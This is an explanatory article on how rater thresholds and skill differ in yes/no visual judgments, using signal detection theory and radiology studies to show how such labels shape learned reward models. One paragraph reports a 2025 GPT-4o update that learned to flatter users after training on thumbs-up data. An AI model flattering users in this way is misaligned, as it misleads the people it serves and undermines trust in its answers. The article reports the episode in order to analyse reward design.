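# How Rater Thresholds and Observer Variability in Visual Judgments Affect Learned Reward Models

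## What do a rater's yes and no tell a reward model?

A reward model scores the outputs of another machine-learning model. It takes in a picture or a passage of text and returns a single number that predicts how favourably people would judge it. Developers fit the reward model to judgments that people have already made, then use its scores to train the other model or to pick the best of that model's outputs. A few thousand human judgments can therefore steer a system that produces millions of outputs no person looks at.

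Much of the feedback from human raters is binary, a yes or no given to one item at a time. Suppose two raters look at a generated portrait whose left hand has six fingers, and one marks it good while the other marks it bad. The rater who marked it good may have missed the extra finger, or may have noticed it and not thought it was enough to fail the picture, but the stored data is the same either way.

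Signal detection theory, a statistical model of yes/no decisions from the 1950s, measures a rater's perceptual skill separately from the rater's threshold for saying yes. Psychologists use it in experiments on vision and hearing, and radiology researchers have used it to measure how much expert readers of the same scans differ in skill and how much they differ in threshold.

### From labels to a score

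Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, ran the whole procedure on images. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5 to make about 27,500 pictures from short prompts that specified a colour, a number of objects, a background, or a combination of these. Labellers saw three pictures from the same prompt at a time and marked each one good if it matched the prompt and bad if it did not. They could skip hard cases. In the final data set, labellers had marked 46.5% of the pictures good and 48.5% bad, and had skipped 5%.

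Each label then becomes a number y, 1 for good and 0 for bad. Lee and colleagues fitted their reward model r(x), where x is a picture together with its prompt, by squared error, which means adjusting the model until the average of

(y − r(x))²

over the labelled pictures is as small as possible. The prediction that minimises squared error is the average of the labels. So if raters call 70% of some kind of picture good, the best-fitting score for that kind is 0.70. The usual alternative is a logistic fit, in which the score can be any real number and the function σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−r)) converts it into a probability of a "good" label. The best-fitting score for the same pictures is then the log-odds, ln(0.70/0.30) ≈ 0.85. The scales differ and the target does not: both fits aim at the probability that a rater says yes. Quality enters only through its effect on that probability.

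Lee and colleagues used the scores to fine-tune the generator, weighting each picture's loss by its reward so that high-scoring pictures had more influence on training than low-scoring ones. They also tried rejection sampling, generating several pictures and keeping those with the highest scores. In their human evaluation, fine-tuning improved the match between picture and prompt by up to 47% but somewhat reduced image fidelity.

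Reinforcement learning is a third use, and its best-known example of binary feedback involves text. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company has its language model write responses, rates them with a mix of reward signals, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from users as a reward signal. The updated model flattered users noticeably more, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI blamed a combination of changes and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The episode shows that thumbs data has been used to train a product with a very large audience, but it doesn't isolate the effect of strict or lenient users.

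Raters can also make a pairwise comparison, a judgment of which of two items is better. The standard statistical treatment is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model amounts to logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, explains. Adding 10 to every score would leave every predicted preference unchanged, so a score from such a model has no absolute meaning. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes training on rankings as common practice for language models, while up-or-down votes on single responses are among the most common ways to gather feedback from products in use. Some projects use both kinds of feedback, depending on the task. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) presents a method for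 keeping unwanted content out of image generators. It fits binary labels by squared error where annotation guidelines are clear, as for nudity, and uses rankings and Bradley–Terry for other concepts.

Neither kind of fit, in its standard form, has a term for the rater. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of annotator effects as one of Bradley–Terry's assumptions and adds that they often fail in practice. The binary fit of Lee and colleagues makes the same assumption implicitly, since each record contains only a picture, a prompt and a label.

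### Evidence and threshold

Signal detection theory divides cases into positives, which here are the pictures above that truly match their prompt, and negatives, which are the ones that don't. The standard version, which Landy sets out in detail in *Signal Detection Theory*, reduces everything the rater perceives about a picture to one number, the strength of the evidence that it is a positive. That number is noisy because the same rater may notice more or less in the same picture on another day, and because pictures of the same kind differ in how obvious they are. The model assumes that the evidence follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution for each kind of case, with a higher mean for positives and the same spread for both. The two curves overlap, so some negatives produce more evidence than some positives, and no rule can sort them all correctly.

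The rater deals with this by choosing a threshold, also known as a criterion, and saying yes whenever the evidence exceeds it. The share of positives that get a yes is the hit rate, H. The share of negatives that get a yes is the false-alarm rate, FA. Two formulas turn this pair of rates into separate measures of skill and leaning:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the curve below it, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) ≈ 1. The quantity d′ ("d-prime"), or sensitivity, is the distance between the means of the two curves in units of their common standard deviation. At d′ = 0 the rater is guessing. The quantity c, the response bias, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the curves. Positive c means that the rater is reluctant to say yes, negative c that the rater says it readily. (Doctors use "sensitivity"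 for the hit rate, which depends on the threshold, whereas d′ does not.)

In an example from Landy, an observer sees 60 positives and 60 negatives, and says yes to 47 of the positives and 21 of the negatives. The hit rate is 0.783 and the false-alarm rate is 0.35, with z-values of 0.784 and −0.385. So d′ is 1.17 and c is −0.20, which indicates a slight bias toward saying yes. The formulas fail if either rate is 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. One standard fix is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms, correct rejections) before calculating the rates.

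For a fixed d′, lowering the threshold yields more hits and more false alarms, and raising it yields fewer of both. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows all the pairs of hit and false-alarm rates possible at that d′. A rater with a higher d′ has a curve that bows further towards the corner with all hits and no false alarms, while a stricter rater with the same d′ sits at a different point on the same curve. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive produces more evidence than a randomly chosen negative, which is about 0.86 for d′ = 1.5.

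Researchers can trace the curve by asking the same person to be more or less cautious in different sessions, but collecting confidence ratings takes less work. A five-step scale from "surely not" to "surely yes" can be split into no and yes at four places, and each split gives one point on the curve.

### Two raters with the same eye

Two hypothetical raters both have d′ = 1.5, but one is lenient (c = −0.5) and the other is strict (c = +0.5). Half of the pictures they see are truly good. The table adds a neutral rater with the same d′ for comparison.

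| | Lenient (c = −0.5) | Neutral (c = 0) | Strict (c = +0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Share of correct labels | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Share of pictures called good | 65% | 50% | 35% |

The lenient and strict raters have equally sharp perception and are right equally often, but the lenient rater approves nearly twice as many pictures. Someone who compared only their yes-rates would think they had seen different batches.

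Teams that collect labels often check them by measuring agreement, usually with Cohen's kappa. Kappa corrects the observed agreement, p_o, for the agreement p_c that two raters with the same yes-rates would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_c) / (1 − p_c)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. If the lenient and strict raters make their errors independently, they agree on 58% of the pictures, chance alone would give 46%, and kappa is about 0.22. Two neutral raters of the same skill would reach about 0.30. An analyst who assumed both raters were neutral would infer a d′ of about 1.26 from the 0.22, mistaking a difference in standards for lower skill.

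The gap between thresholds accounts for less of the disagreement than the raters' errors do. Even the neutral pair has a kappa of only 0.30, because two people who are each right 77% of the time, with independent errors, agree on just 65% of pictures. Real raters probably make errors on some of the same hard pictures, which would raise agreement, but the threshold gap limits how far kappa can rise. If the lenient and strict raters perceived every picture identically, the lenient one would approve everything the strict one did and more. Kappa would still be only about 0.46, the maximum possible with yes-rates of 65% and 35%.

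Kappa also changes with prevalence, the share of true positives in the batch. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) show this with a visual grading task in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*. Two veterinary ophthalmologists examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit to breed. They agreed on 53 of the 60, or 88%, but kappa was 0.18. They had agreed on "yes" for 52 dogs and "no" for only one, so chance could account for most of the agreement. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the data to have 27 shared yeses and 26 shared noes, with the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. They also calculated that the highest kappa possible with the examiners' actual yes-rates, 97% and 88%, was 0.41.

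The same thing happens to the neutral pair in the table, whose kappa falls from 0.30 to 0.13 if only 10% of the pictures are good, even though neither rater has changed. *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*, a systematic review of studies that compare readers of medical images, raises the same problem and points out that most such studies interpret kappa with verbal grades ("slight", "moderate", "substantial") that their inventors described as arbitrary. Low agreement can come from thresholds, prevalence, real confusion, or all three at once, so it does not by itself show that raters discriminate poorly.

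A rater's threshold affects a reward model even when there is only one rater. A squared-error model that is trained on the lenient rater's labels and can distinguish only good pictures from bad will score good pictures 0.89 and bad ones 0.40. The same kind of model trained on the strict rater's labels will score them 0.60 and 0.11. Rejection sampling depends only on the order of the scores, so it would make the same choices with either model. Reward-weighted fine-tuning depends on their size, so it would give a bad picture 45% as much weight as a good one with the lenient rater's model, but only 18% as much with the strict rater's. Pooling both raters' labels would produce scores that match neither rater's model.

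### When a threshold is the right one

It is tempting to treat any c other than zero as a fault to correct. Signal detection theory gives little support for that. A rater who wants to keep the total cost of errors low should say yes when the likelihood ratio (how much more probable the evidence is for a positive than for a negative) exceeds a value β:

β = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

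where p is the prevalence, and "cost" means how much worse the wrong answer is than the right one. With normal curves of equal spread, the likelihood ratio at a distance e from the midpoint is exp(d′e). Setting it equal to β and solving for e gives the best threshold:

c* = (1/d′) × [ln((1 − p)/p) + ln(cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

At 50% prevalence with equal costs, both logarithms are zero and the midpoint is best. But the lenient rater's c of −0.5 is right for someone who thinks a miss is about 2.1 times as bad as a false alarm, or who thinks the two errors are equally bad and expects 68% of the pictures to be good. The strict rater's threshold is right under the opposite beliefs. Both sets of beliefs are plausible, so two conscientious people who were never told what the labels are for, or how many good pictures to expect, could easily set thresholds one standard deviation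 apart.

The two terms can also push the threshold in opposite directions. Landy's examples are airport baggage screeners and radiologists. Weapons and tumours are rare, which favours a strict threshold, but missing one is terrible, which favours a lenient one. With d′ = 1.5, a prevalence of 10% and equal costs, the best threshold is c = 1.46. A rater who uses it makes the fewest errors possible but misses about three quarters of all positives. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the two terms cancel and the midpoint is best again.

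The factor 1/d′ puts the best threshold further from the midpoint for a rater who discriminates less well, because weaker evidence should count for less against what the rater already expects. Halving d′ to 0.75, for example, doubles the optimal c. So if two raters each use their best threshold on a lopsided batch, the less skilled one will also look more biased.

People follow the formula only roughly. Landy reports that observers typically shift their thresholds in the right direction when prevalence or payoffs change, but not far enough. In *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice*, Kornbrot (2005) draws the same conclusion from earlier experiments. A measured threshold therefore reflects what a rater believes and values, but less strongly than the formula predicts.

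### Where the model stops holding

d′ can be cleanly separated from c only if the two curves have equal spread, and often they don't, because stronger stimuli tend to produce more variable impressions. Suppose the evidence has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for bad pictures, but mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1.5 for good ones. A rater who says yes above 0.25 will then appear to have a d′ of 1.08, and a rater who says yes above 1.25 a d′ of 1.42, although the two perceive the pictures identically. The strict rater looks more skilled only because of the threshold. More generally, Kornbrot points out that with unequal variances, d′ from a single cut is no longer free of bias. The remedy is to collect several points on the ROC curve, for instance through confidence ratings. Plotted as z-values, the points fall on a straight line whose slope is the ratio of the two spreads, so researchers can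 check whether the simple formulas apply, which they can't do with a single yes or no per picture.

A second assumption is that the evidence lies along one line. A prompt like "two green dogs in a city" sets at least three requirements, and a rater can be strict about the number of dogs but relaxed about the shade of green, and so have no single threshold. If the true standard weighs number and colour equally, the formulas will still return a d′ and a c for this rater, but the d′ will be too low because some of the apparent noise is a difference in weighting. The problem is presumably worse for open-ended judgments, such as whether a picture is beautiful.

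The most serious limit for reward modelling is that hit and false-alarm rates can't be calculated without knowing which items are truly positive. In cancer screening, a biopsy can settle many cases, but there is no comparable test for whether a generated picture is good. Without one, we can measure only the yes-rate, and many combinations of rater and batch produce the same yes-rate. The strict rater in the table approves 35% of a batch in which half the pictures are good. A neutral rater with the same d′ would approve the same share of a batch in which only 23% are good.

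Lee and colleagues found that raters approved 70.4% of the pictures generated from colour prompts but only 34.4% of those from prompts that asked for a number of objects. They conclude that the generator struggles with counting, which is very likely true. But raters may also apply a harsher standard to counts, because a wrong number of dogs is hard to excuse, whereas a dog can be more or less green. We can't tell from the percentages how much of the gap this explains.

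The difficulty is easiest to see if quality is a matter of degree instead of two kinds of case. Write s for the latent quality of a picture (the unobserved degree to which it has the property in question), t for the rater's threshold on the same scale, and τ for the spread of the rater's perceptual noise. Then

P(yes) = Φ((s − t) / τ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve below a point. Quality and threshold appear only as a difference. Raise every picture's quality by one unit and the rater's threshold by one unit, and every label keeps the same probability as before. A reward model fitted to this rater's labels can rank the pictures, but no quantity of such labels will fix where "good" begins.

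## When experts read the same scan differently, is it skill or threshold?

Researchers can't separate a rater's threshold from the rater's skill using labels alone. In medical imaging, they can also check the original reading against what later happened to the patient, such as a tumour growing or an untreated infection getting worse. The field therefore has large collections of yes/no judgments by trained people for which at least part of the truth is known. Experts differ in both skill and threshold, but how much each contributes to their disagreement varies a great deal between mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of the retina.

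### Two readers, one mammogram

In the English breast screening programme, two readers each look at a woman's mammogram (breast X-ray) and decide whether to recall her for more tests. In *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 401,682 women whose two readers had not seen each other's decisions. The data cover 192 readers at 22 centres between 2012 and 2014. A woman counted as having cancer if doctors found it at that screening, at the next one, or in between.

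The two readers agreed on 93.6% of women at their first screening and on 97.2% at later screenings, when readers can compare the new images with old ones. Kappa was 0.62 in both cases because chance agreement also rose, from 83% to 93%, as recalls became rarer (about 9% of women at first screenings and under 4% at later ones).

Quinn and colleagues compared kappa with two measures that depend less on prevalence. Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) is 2p_o − 1, where p_o is the observed agreement. Gwet's agreement coefficient keeps kappa's general form but sets chance agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average yes-rate of the two readers. The correction for chance therefore shrinks when yeses are rare. At later screenings, PABAK rose from 0.87 to 0.94 and Gwet's coefficient rose from 0.92 to 0.97.

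The measures give more sharply conflicting results for women with and without cancer. The last column of the table shows how often both readers wanted to recall a woman when at least one did. It is calculated from the counts that Quinn and colleagues published.

| | Women | Agreement | PABAK | Kappa | Both recalled, if either did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First screening, cancer | 1,279 | 89.8% | 0.80 | 0.79 | 84% |
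| First screening, no cancer | 85,008 | 93.6% | 0.87 | 0.59 | 45% |
| Later screening, cancer | 5,577 | 90.2% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 82% |
| Later screening, no cancer | 309,818 | 97.4% | 0.95 | 0.53 | 38% |

(Quinn and colleagues print a kappa of 0.51 for the last group, but one cell of their table doesn't fit its row and column totals. Correcting it gives 0.53.)

Readers agree less about women with cancer than about women without it when agreement is measured by percentage or PABAK, but more when it is measured by kappa. Quinn and colleagues conclude that kappa is unsuitable for screening, and they are right that it can't be used to compare groups with such different recall rates. But PABAK is only percentage agreement rescaled, and among women without cancer nearly all of that agreement comes from both readers passing an unremarkable image. The last column supports kappa's ordering, because when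 one reader recalls a woman with cancer, the other usually does too, whereas most false alarms come from one reader alone.

False alarms still overlap far more than chance would predict. If the two readers had recalled cancer-free women independently at later screenings, both would have recalled the same woman in about 260 cases. This happened in 4,924 cases, so some healthy breasts look suspicious to almost any reader.

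Neither kappa nor PABAK separates skill from threshold, but the counts allow rough estimates of both if all the first readers are treated as one person. At later screenings, when readers had older images to compare, they discriminated better than at first screenings (d′ of about 1.9, up from 1.5) and were more reluctant to recall (c of about 0.9, up from 0.6). Kappa was the same for first and later screenings. The d′ values are probably too low, because some of the cancers found at the next screening weren't yet visible and because pooling readers with different thresholds lowers the estimate.

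Quinn and colleagues also grouped readers by how often they recalled women in the first six months, then checked how well pairs of them agreed afterwards. Percentage agreement and PABAK were lowest for two high-recall readers and highest for two low-recall readers. If gaps between thresholds caused most of the disagreement, pairs with one high-recall and one low-recall reader should have agreed least. High-recall readers seem to differ in which extra women they recall. More scans fall near a lower threshold, where a small change in either reader's impression can flip the decision, so two readers with the same lenient threshold will disagree often. The comparison is crude because "high" meant 10% or more at first screenings and 7% or more at later ones, with no upper limit, so two high-recall readers could still have quite different thresholds.

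A smaller Dutch study, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009), compared eight radiologists who double-read 106,093 mammograms between 2003 and 2006. It tracked the women for two years to find the cancers that screening had missed. The second reader could see the first reader's opinion but aimed to decide before looking at it. Reading alone, the radiologists would have referred between 0.9% and 1.5% of women and caught between 51.5% and 75.0% of the cancers. Those who referred more women also caught more cancers (correlation 0.75), as one would expect if they were at different points on one ROC curve.

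Moving the threshold along a single curve doesn't explain the full range of hit rates, however. The average hit rate of 63.9% and false-alarm rate of 0.8% imply a d′ of about 2.8. At that d′, a threshold that lowers the referral rate to 0.9% gives a hit rate of about 57%, and one that raises the referral rate to 1.5% gives a hit rate of about 67%. The actual range was more than twice as wide. Some of the excess is chance, since the 95% confidence intervals for the lowest and highest hit rates are 40–63% and 65–85%. Some of it is probably skill, since two of the eight readers were specialist breast radiologists, and they found 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader caught. But months of screening experience had almost no correlation with either referral or detection rates.

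Thresholds also differ between whole programmes. The Dutch radiologists would have referred 1.24% of women on average, while the English first readers recalled 3.9% at later screenings alone. Duijm and colleagues cite an American study in which individual radiologists' rates ranged from 7.7% to 17.2%. Differences in skill or in the women themselves are unlikely to explain gaps of that size. The English programme in effect manages thresholds directly, by setting target recall rates and advising centres to pair low-recall with high-recall readers to balance them.

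### More diagnoses and more misses

Most people would expect the Dutch pattern, in which readers who say yes more often also miss less. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, found the opposite for pneumonia: radiologists who diagnosed it more often also missed more cases. They used records from 1999 to 2015 from emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration, where the radiologist on call typically reads the chest X-rays that doctors order.

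Which radiologist reads a patient's X-ray depends mainly on when and where the patient arrives. Among patients who came to the same facility at similar times, assignment is close to random. Economists call this quasi-random because no one deliberately randomized it. Every radiologist's patients should therefore include the same share with pneumonia, so differences between radiologists' results must come from the radiologists. Chan and colleagues tested this with 77 characteristics of the patients and their X-ray orders. Together these strongly predicted whether a patient got a diagnosis (F-statistic of 608), but they barely predicted whether the patient's radiologist had a high diagnosis rate (F-statistic of 2.3).

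The paper has been through several versions, and descriptions of it give different sample sizes. The records contain 5.5 million X-rays. After dropping repeat X-rays, incomplete records and radiologists with few cases, Chan and colleagues analysed 4,663,840 cases read by 3,199 radiologists. Stanford's *Missed diagnoses*, which describes the article as published in a journal, refers to "more than 4 million potential cases", consistent with the analysed sample. The original 2019 version also started from 5.5 million X-rays, but Chan and colleagues later replaced its estimates, including the shares of variation that skill explains, which changed from 44% and 83% to 39% and 78%.

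A diagnosis here means the patient's record shows pneumonia within about half a day of the X-ray order. A miss means the patient had no such diagnosis at first but received one between 12 hours and 10 days later. The miss rate is the share of *all* a radiologist's patients who leave with undiagnosed pneumonia, so it isn't one minus the hit rate. Nobody can check positive diagnoses in the same way, because after a course of antibiotics it is often impossible to tell whether the patient ever had pneumonia.

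Radiologists varied widely in both their diagnosis rates and their miss rates. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving a patient between the same percentiles of miss rates would raise the chance of leaving with undiagnosed pneumonia from 0.2% to 1.8%. These figures exclude about a third of X-rays, which doctors had ordered for unrelated reasons, such as a broken rib, and allow for pneumonia that developed after the visit.

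Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more. For every 100 additional diagnoses there were about 29 additional misses.

A difference in threshold alone can't explain why one radiologist diagnoses more patients than another and also misses more cases. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. Radiologist A diagnoses it in 90 patients, with 40 correct diagnoses, 50 false alarms and 10 missed cases. If A lowered the threshold and diagnosed 20 more patients, each new diagnosis would either catch a missed case or add a false alarm, so the number of misses couldn't rise. Radiologist B diagnoses 110 patients from an identical group but catches only 34 cases, with 76 false alarms and 16 misses, a result A couldn't get at any threshold.

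In general, if two radiologists have equal skill and similar patients, then

−1 ≤ (difference in miss rates) / (difference in diagnosis rates) ≤ 0

The lower limit applies when every extra diagnosis is correct, and the upper limit when every one is a false alarm. The estimate across all radiologists was +0.29, with a standard error of 0.03. The same inequality can rank some pairs of radiologists by skill without knowing which diagnoses were right. A radiologist who diagnoses more patients than another and also misses more cases is less skilled. So is one who diagnoses 10 fewer patients but misses 15 more, because making 10 fewer diagnoses can explain at most 10 of the extra misses.

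In the full sample, radiologists who diagnosed more often saw slightly sicker patients, which could explain some of their additional misses. Patients' characteristics alone predicted about 10 more misses per 100 extra diagnoses. Chan and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis at 44 of the 104 sites, where patients' ages showed no sign of non-random assignment. There, patients' characteristics predicted only 2 more misses per 100 extra diagnoses, but the actual figure rose to 34. This is hard to explain without differences in skill.

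### Why weaker readers say yes more often

Radiologists differ in skill, and the less skilled ones diagnose more. To explain why, Chan and colleagues fitted a model in which each patient has an underlying level of illness, each radiologist perceives it with some noise, and skill, α, is the correlation between the actual and perceived levels. The average α was 0.85, ranging from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. Radiologists behaved as if missing a case was about 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm, and this ratio varied fairly little, from 5.6 to 7.9.

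If missing a case of pneumonia is 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm, a radiologist should diagnose pneumonia whenever its probability exceeds 1/(1 + 6.7), or 13%. A skilled radiologist looking at a slightly cloudy lung can often get the probability well below that. A less skilled one with the same values and the same rule can't rule pneumonia out from the same scan, and so diagnoses it.

In the model, the best threshold is

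τ* = [ν − √(1 − α²) × Φ⁻¹(β/(1 + β))] / α

where β is the cost ratio, ν is the level of illness at which a patient counts as having pneumonia, and Φ⁻¹ is the function called z in the formulas for d′ and c. The estimated ν is 1.635, equivalent to a prevalence of 5.1%. Putting in the average cost ratio, a radiologist at the 10th percentile of skill should diagnose about 11.8% of patients, and one at the 90th percentile about 9.5%. That gap of 2.3 percentage points arises between two people with identical values, and it is a large part of the 3.4-point spread in actual diagnosis rates.

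The effect reverses at low levels of skill. With these estimates, when α is below about 0.72, a less skilled radiologist should diagnose fewer patients. A radiologist who could see nothing useful in an X-ray would do best to diagnose no one, since the average patient's 5.1% risk is below the 13% cut-off. Almost all the radiologists have an α above 0.72, so in this setting less skill goes with more diagnoses, but the same may not be true of other groups of raters.

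Whether weaker readers count as lenient can depend on the measure. Chan and colleagues put every radiologist's impressions on a scale with the same overall spread, so a lower threshold always means more diagnoses. A lower response bias, c, doesn't always mean more diagnoses when readers differ in skill. In the standard two-curve model, with the same prevalence and costs, the best c is 0.41 for a reader whose d′ is 2.5 and 0.68 for one whose d′ is 1.5. The weaker reader is stricter as measured by c, but still diagnoses more patients (9.9% against 8.7%) because noisier evidence pushes more healthy people over the threshold.

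To estimate the overall effect of skill, Chan and colleagues simulated radiologists who all had average skill but kept their own cost ratios. Variation in diagnosis rates fell by 39% and variation in miss rates by 78%. When they instead gave everyone the same cost ratio and left skill unchanged, variation in diagnosis rates fell by 29% and variation in miss rates hardly changed. The 39% includes differences in threshold caused by differences in skill, because the simulated radiologists reset their thresholds to suit their new skill.

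Requiring all radiologists to diagnose at the same rate would therefore make the less skilled ones clear patients whom they had good reason to treat. Chan and colleagues estimated the effect on a scale where 0 is the current situation and 1 is no errors. The best uniform threshold scored −0.002, with a standard error of 0.015. It reduced false alarms by about 3% but increased misses, which are more harmful, by about 3%. So there is little evidence that uniformity either harms or helps. Raising the skill of the bottom quarter of radiologists to the 25th percentile scored +0.059, and letting two radiologists pool their impressions scored +0.348. The last number is an upper limit because it assumes that the two never make the same mistake for the same reason, but the English mammogram readers shared many of their false alarms.

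The study's "skill" covers more than reading the scan. The ordering doctor makes the final diagnosis in consultation with the radiologist, so a radiologist who sees the pneumonia but writes a confusing report will look unskilled. Higher-skilled radiologists spent longer on their reports and wrote shorter ones, which suggests that effort and clarity contribute. "Preferences" is also a broad category and could include radiologists' mistaken beliefs about their own ability. The exact percentages depend on the model's assumptions, such as normal distributions and no correlation between skill and cost ratio. The positive slope between diagnoses and misses is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on these assumptions.

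The ultrasound study *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* (Pillong, Walzer and colleagues, 2026) found a similar link on a much smaller scale. Six examiners classified 149 growths in the parotid gland, a salivary gland, as benign or malignant. Laboratory examination of the tissue had shown that 47 were malignant. The examiners' d′ ranged from 0.83 to 2.52. The two with the lowest values, a final-year medical student and a neuroradiologist, were also the only two with a negative c, meaning they leaned toward calling growths malignant.

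Rational adjustment doesn't fully explain this. If all six examiners had the same beliefs about prevalence and costs, their best thresholds would all lie on the same side of the midpoint, whatever their d′. Either the examiners had different beliefs, or the differences in c are partly noise. It is impossible to tell which with only six examiners and several confidence intervals for c that include zero. Unanimous labels can also be wrong. Pillong and colleagues found four growths that every examiner misclassified in the same way.

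### Same order, different labels

The best evidence for differences in threshold comes from retinopathy of prematurity, a disease of the retinal blood vessels that can blind babies born early. Doctors look for "plus disease", in which the vessels at the back of the eye become wide and twisted, because they often base treatment on whether it is present. They classify each eye as normal, pre-plus or plus.

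Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, asked six experts, each with at least ten years of experience, to classify the same 34 photographs. The experts also compared photographs in pairs, choosing the one with more severe disease. The researchers then ranked the photographs from each expert's comparisons using the Elo method, which chess organisations use to rate players from their wins and losses.

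The experts agreed poorly on which eyes had plus disease but largely agreed on which eyes were worse. The mean weighted kappa for their labels, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.27, and it ranged from 0.06 to 0.63 between pairs of experts. Their orderings of the eyes by severity had a mean correlation of 0.84, with a range from 0.74 to 0.93.

Kappa and correlation are different scales, so the gap between 0.27 and 0.84 looks larger than it is. If two graders' impressions follow normal distributions with correlation ρ, and both split the images at the median, their kappa will be (2/π) × arcsin ρ. A correlation of 0.84 would therefore give a kappa of about 0.63, even with identical thresholds. The gap between the expected kappa and 0.27 may be smaller still, because a ranking built from many comparisons averages out an expert's momentary errors and a single label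 doesn't. If the correlation between single impressions were only 0.6, the expected kappa would be 0.41.

Even then, different thresholds could easily bring agreement down to 0.27. Two graders who ranked the images in the same order would have a kappa of only 0.27 if one called 72% of them diseased and the other 28%.

The companion study, *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity* by Campbell, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues, looked for those thresholds directly. Eight experts classified two sets of photographs, one of 100 and one of 34. Agreement was again poor, with a mean weighted kappa of 0.30. The researchers then ordered the photographs by average severity and looked at where each expert's labels changed from normal to pre-plus and from pre-plus to plus. These cut points differed between experts, and each expert was consistently stricter or more lenient than the others.

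Campbell and colleagues also fitted a model in which each score is the sum of an image effect and an expert effect. It explained 82% of the variation in scores in the larger set and 66% in the smaller one. The remaining 18% and 34% include everything that an expert's fixed strictness can't explain, such as lapses or differences in how experts weigh width and twistedness. Thresholds therefore explain most, but not all, of the differences between these experts.

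One weakness is that the severity order came from the experts' own labels, so it was bound to fit them to some extent. Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues found that the order from average labels correlated at 0.92 with the order from comparisons, which eases this concern. A deeper problem is that plus disease has no independent test. The reference diagnosis in the companion study combined three graders' opinions with the result of the clinical examination. Without an independent standard, researchers can't calculate d′, and the experts could in principle all share the same mistaken idea of severity. The studies do establish that the experts perceived severity in much the same way but used different thresholds.

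If thresholds vary that much between experts, they ought to affect who gets treated. Austeng and colleagues tested this in Norway, where one region had treated more babies for the disease than the others and known risk factors couldn't explain the difference. According to The Ophthalmologist's *ROP Variability Across Norway* (2026), all 15 ophthalmologists in the country who make these treatment decisions independently, from five centres, graded 180 photographs. The centre in the region with more treatment tended to diagnose plus disease less readily than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if a lenient threshold explained the extra treatment.

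Thresholds differed in the Norwegian study. As a group, the Norwegian doctors called fewer eyes pre-plus or plus than the American reference standard did. Disagreement was concentrated near the boundaries between categories, where an AI-derived severity score also placed the most disputed images. But the Norwegian doctors disagreed little with each other, and their differences didn't correspond to regional treatment rates. Treatment also depends on the stage of the disease, which the study left out. The doctors knew about the regional differences before they took part, so those from the high-treatment region may have graded more cautiously than usual, and the thresholds measured in the study may not be the ones they use in the clinic.

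### When each explanation holds

The retinal and pneumonia studies reached different results partly because their tasks differ. The vessels in a retinal photograph are easy to see, but an expert has to judge how wide and twisted they are. These are matters of degree, and the boundaries between categories are set by convention, so people with similar training can see the same thing and still disagree about the label. Pneumonia is either present or not, whatever the radiologist's standards, but on an X-ray it may be a faint shadow that resembles several other conditions. Because the evidence is hard to see and interpret, skill can vary more. Screening mammograms seem to fall between the two. The Dutch radiologists' hit rates rose with their referral rates, but the hit rates varied more than differences in threshold alone would explain.

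The choice of raters also matters. The retinal studies recruited a few leading specialists with long experience and publications in the field, which would tend to narrow differences in skill. Chan and colleagues had more than 3,000 radiologists of every level, many of whom spent most of their time on other kinds of scan. A retinal study with a similarly broad group might find more variation in skill. However, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues included non-experts in a larger ranking exercise, and they ordered the images much as the experts did. The mean correlation between graders was 0.97.

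Each study's design was also better at detecting the kind of difference the study found. The retinal researchers had several experts judge the same images, so they could compare the experts' orderings, but they had no independent ground truth. Chan and colleagues could check readings against later diagnoses, but because only one radiologist read each X-ray, they couldn't directly compare how two radiologists ranked the same patients. Even so, the positive slope in the pneumonia data rules out equal skill, and the close agreement on order in the retinal data is hard to reconcile with large differences in perception.

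Judging generated pictures probably involves both kinds of task. Counting the fingers on a hand is closer to finding pneumonia, because it has a right answer that a careless rater will miss. Deciding whether a slightly odd hand spoils an otherwise good portrait is closer to grading plus disease. A single good/bad label covers both tasks, so the same raters could differ mainly in skill on one picture and mainly in threshold on the next.

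## What makes one rater's threshold move?

A rater's threshold moves, which makes differences between raters harder to correct. One cause is a change in how often the target appears.

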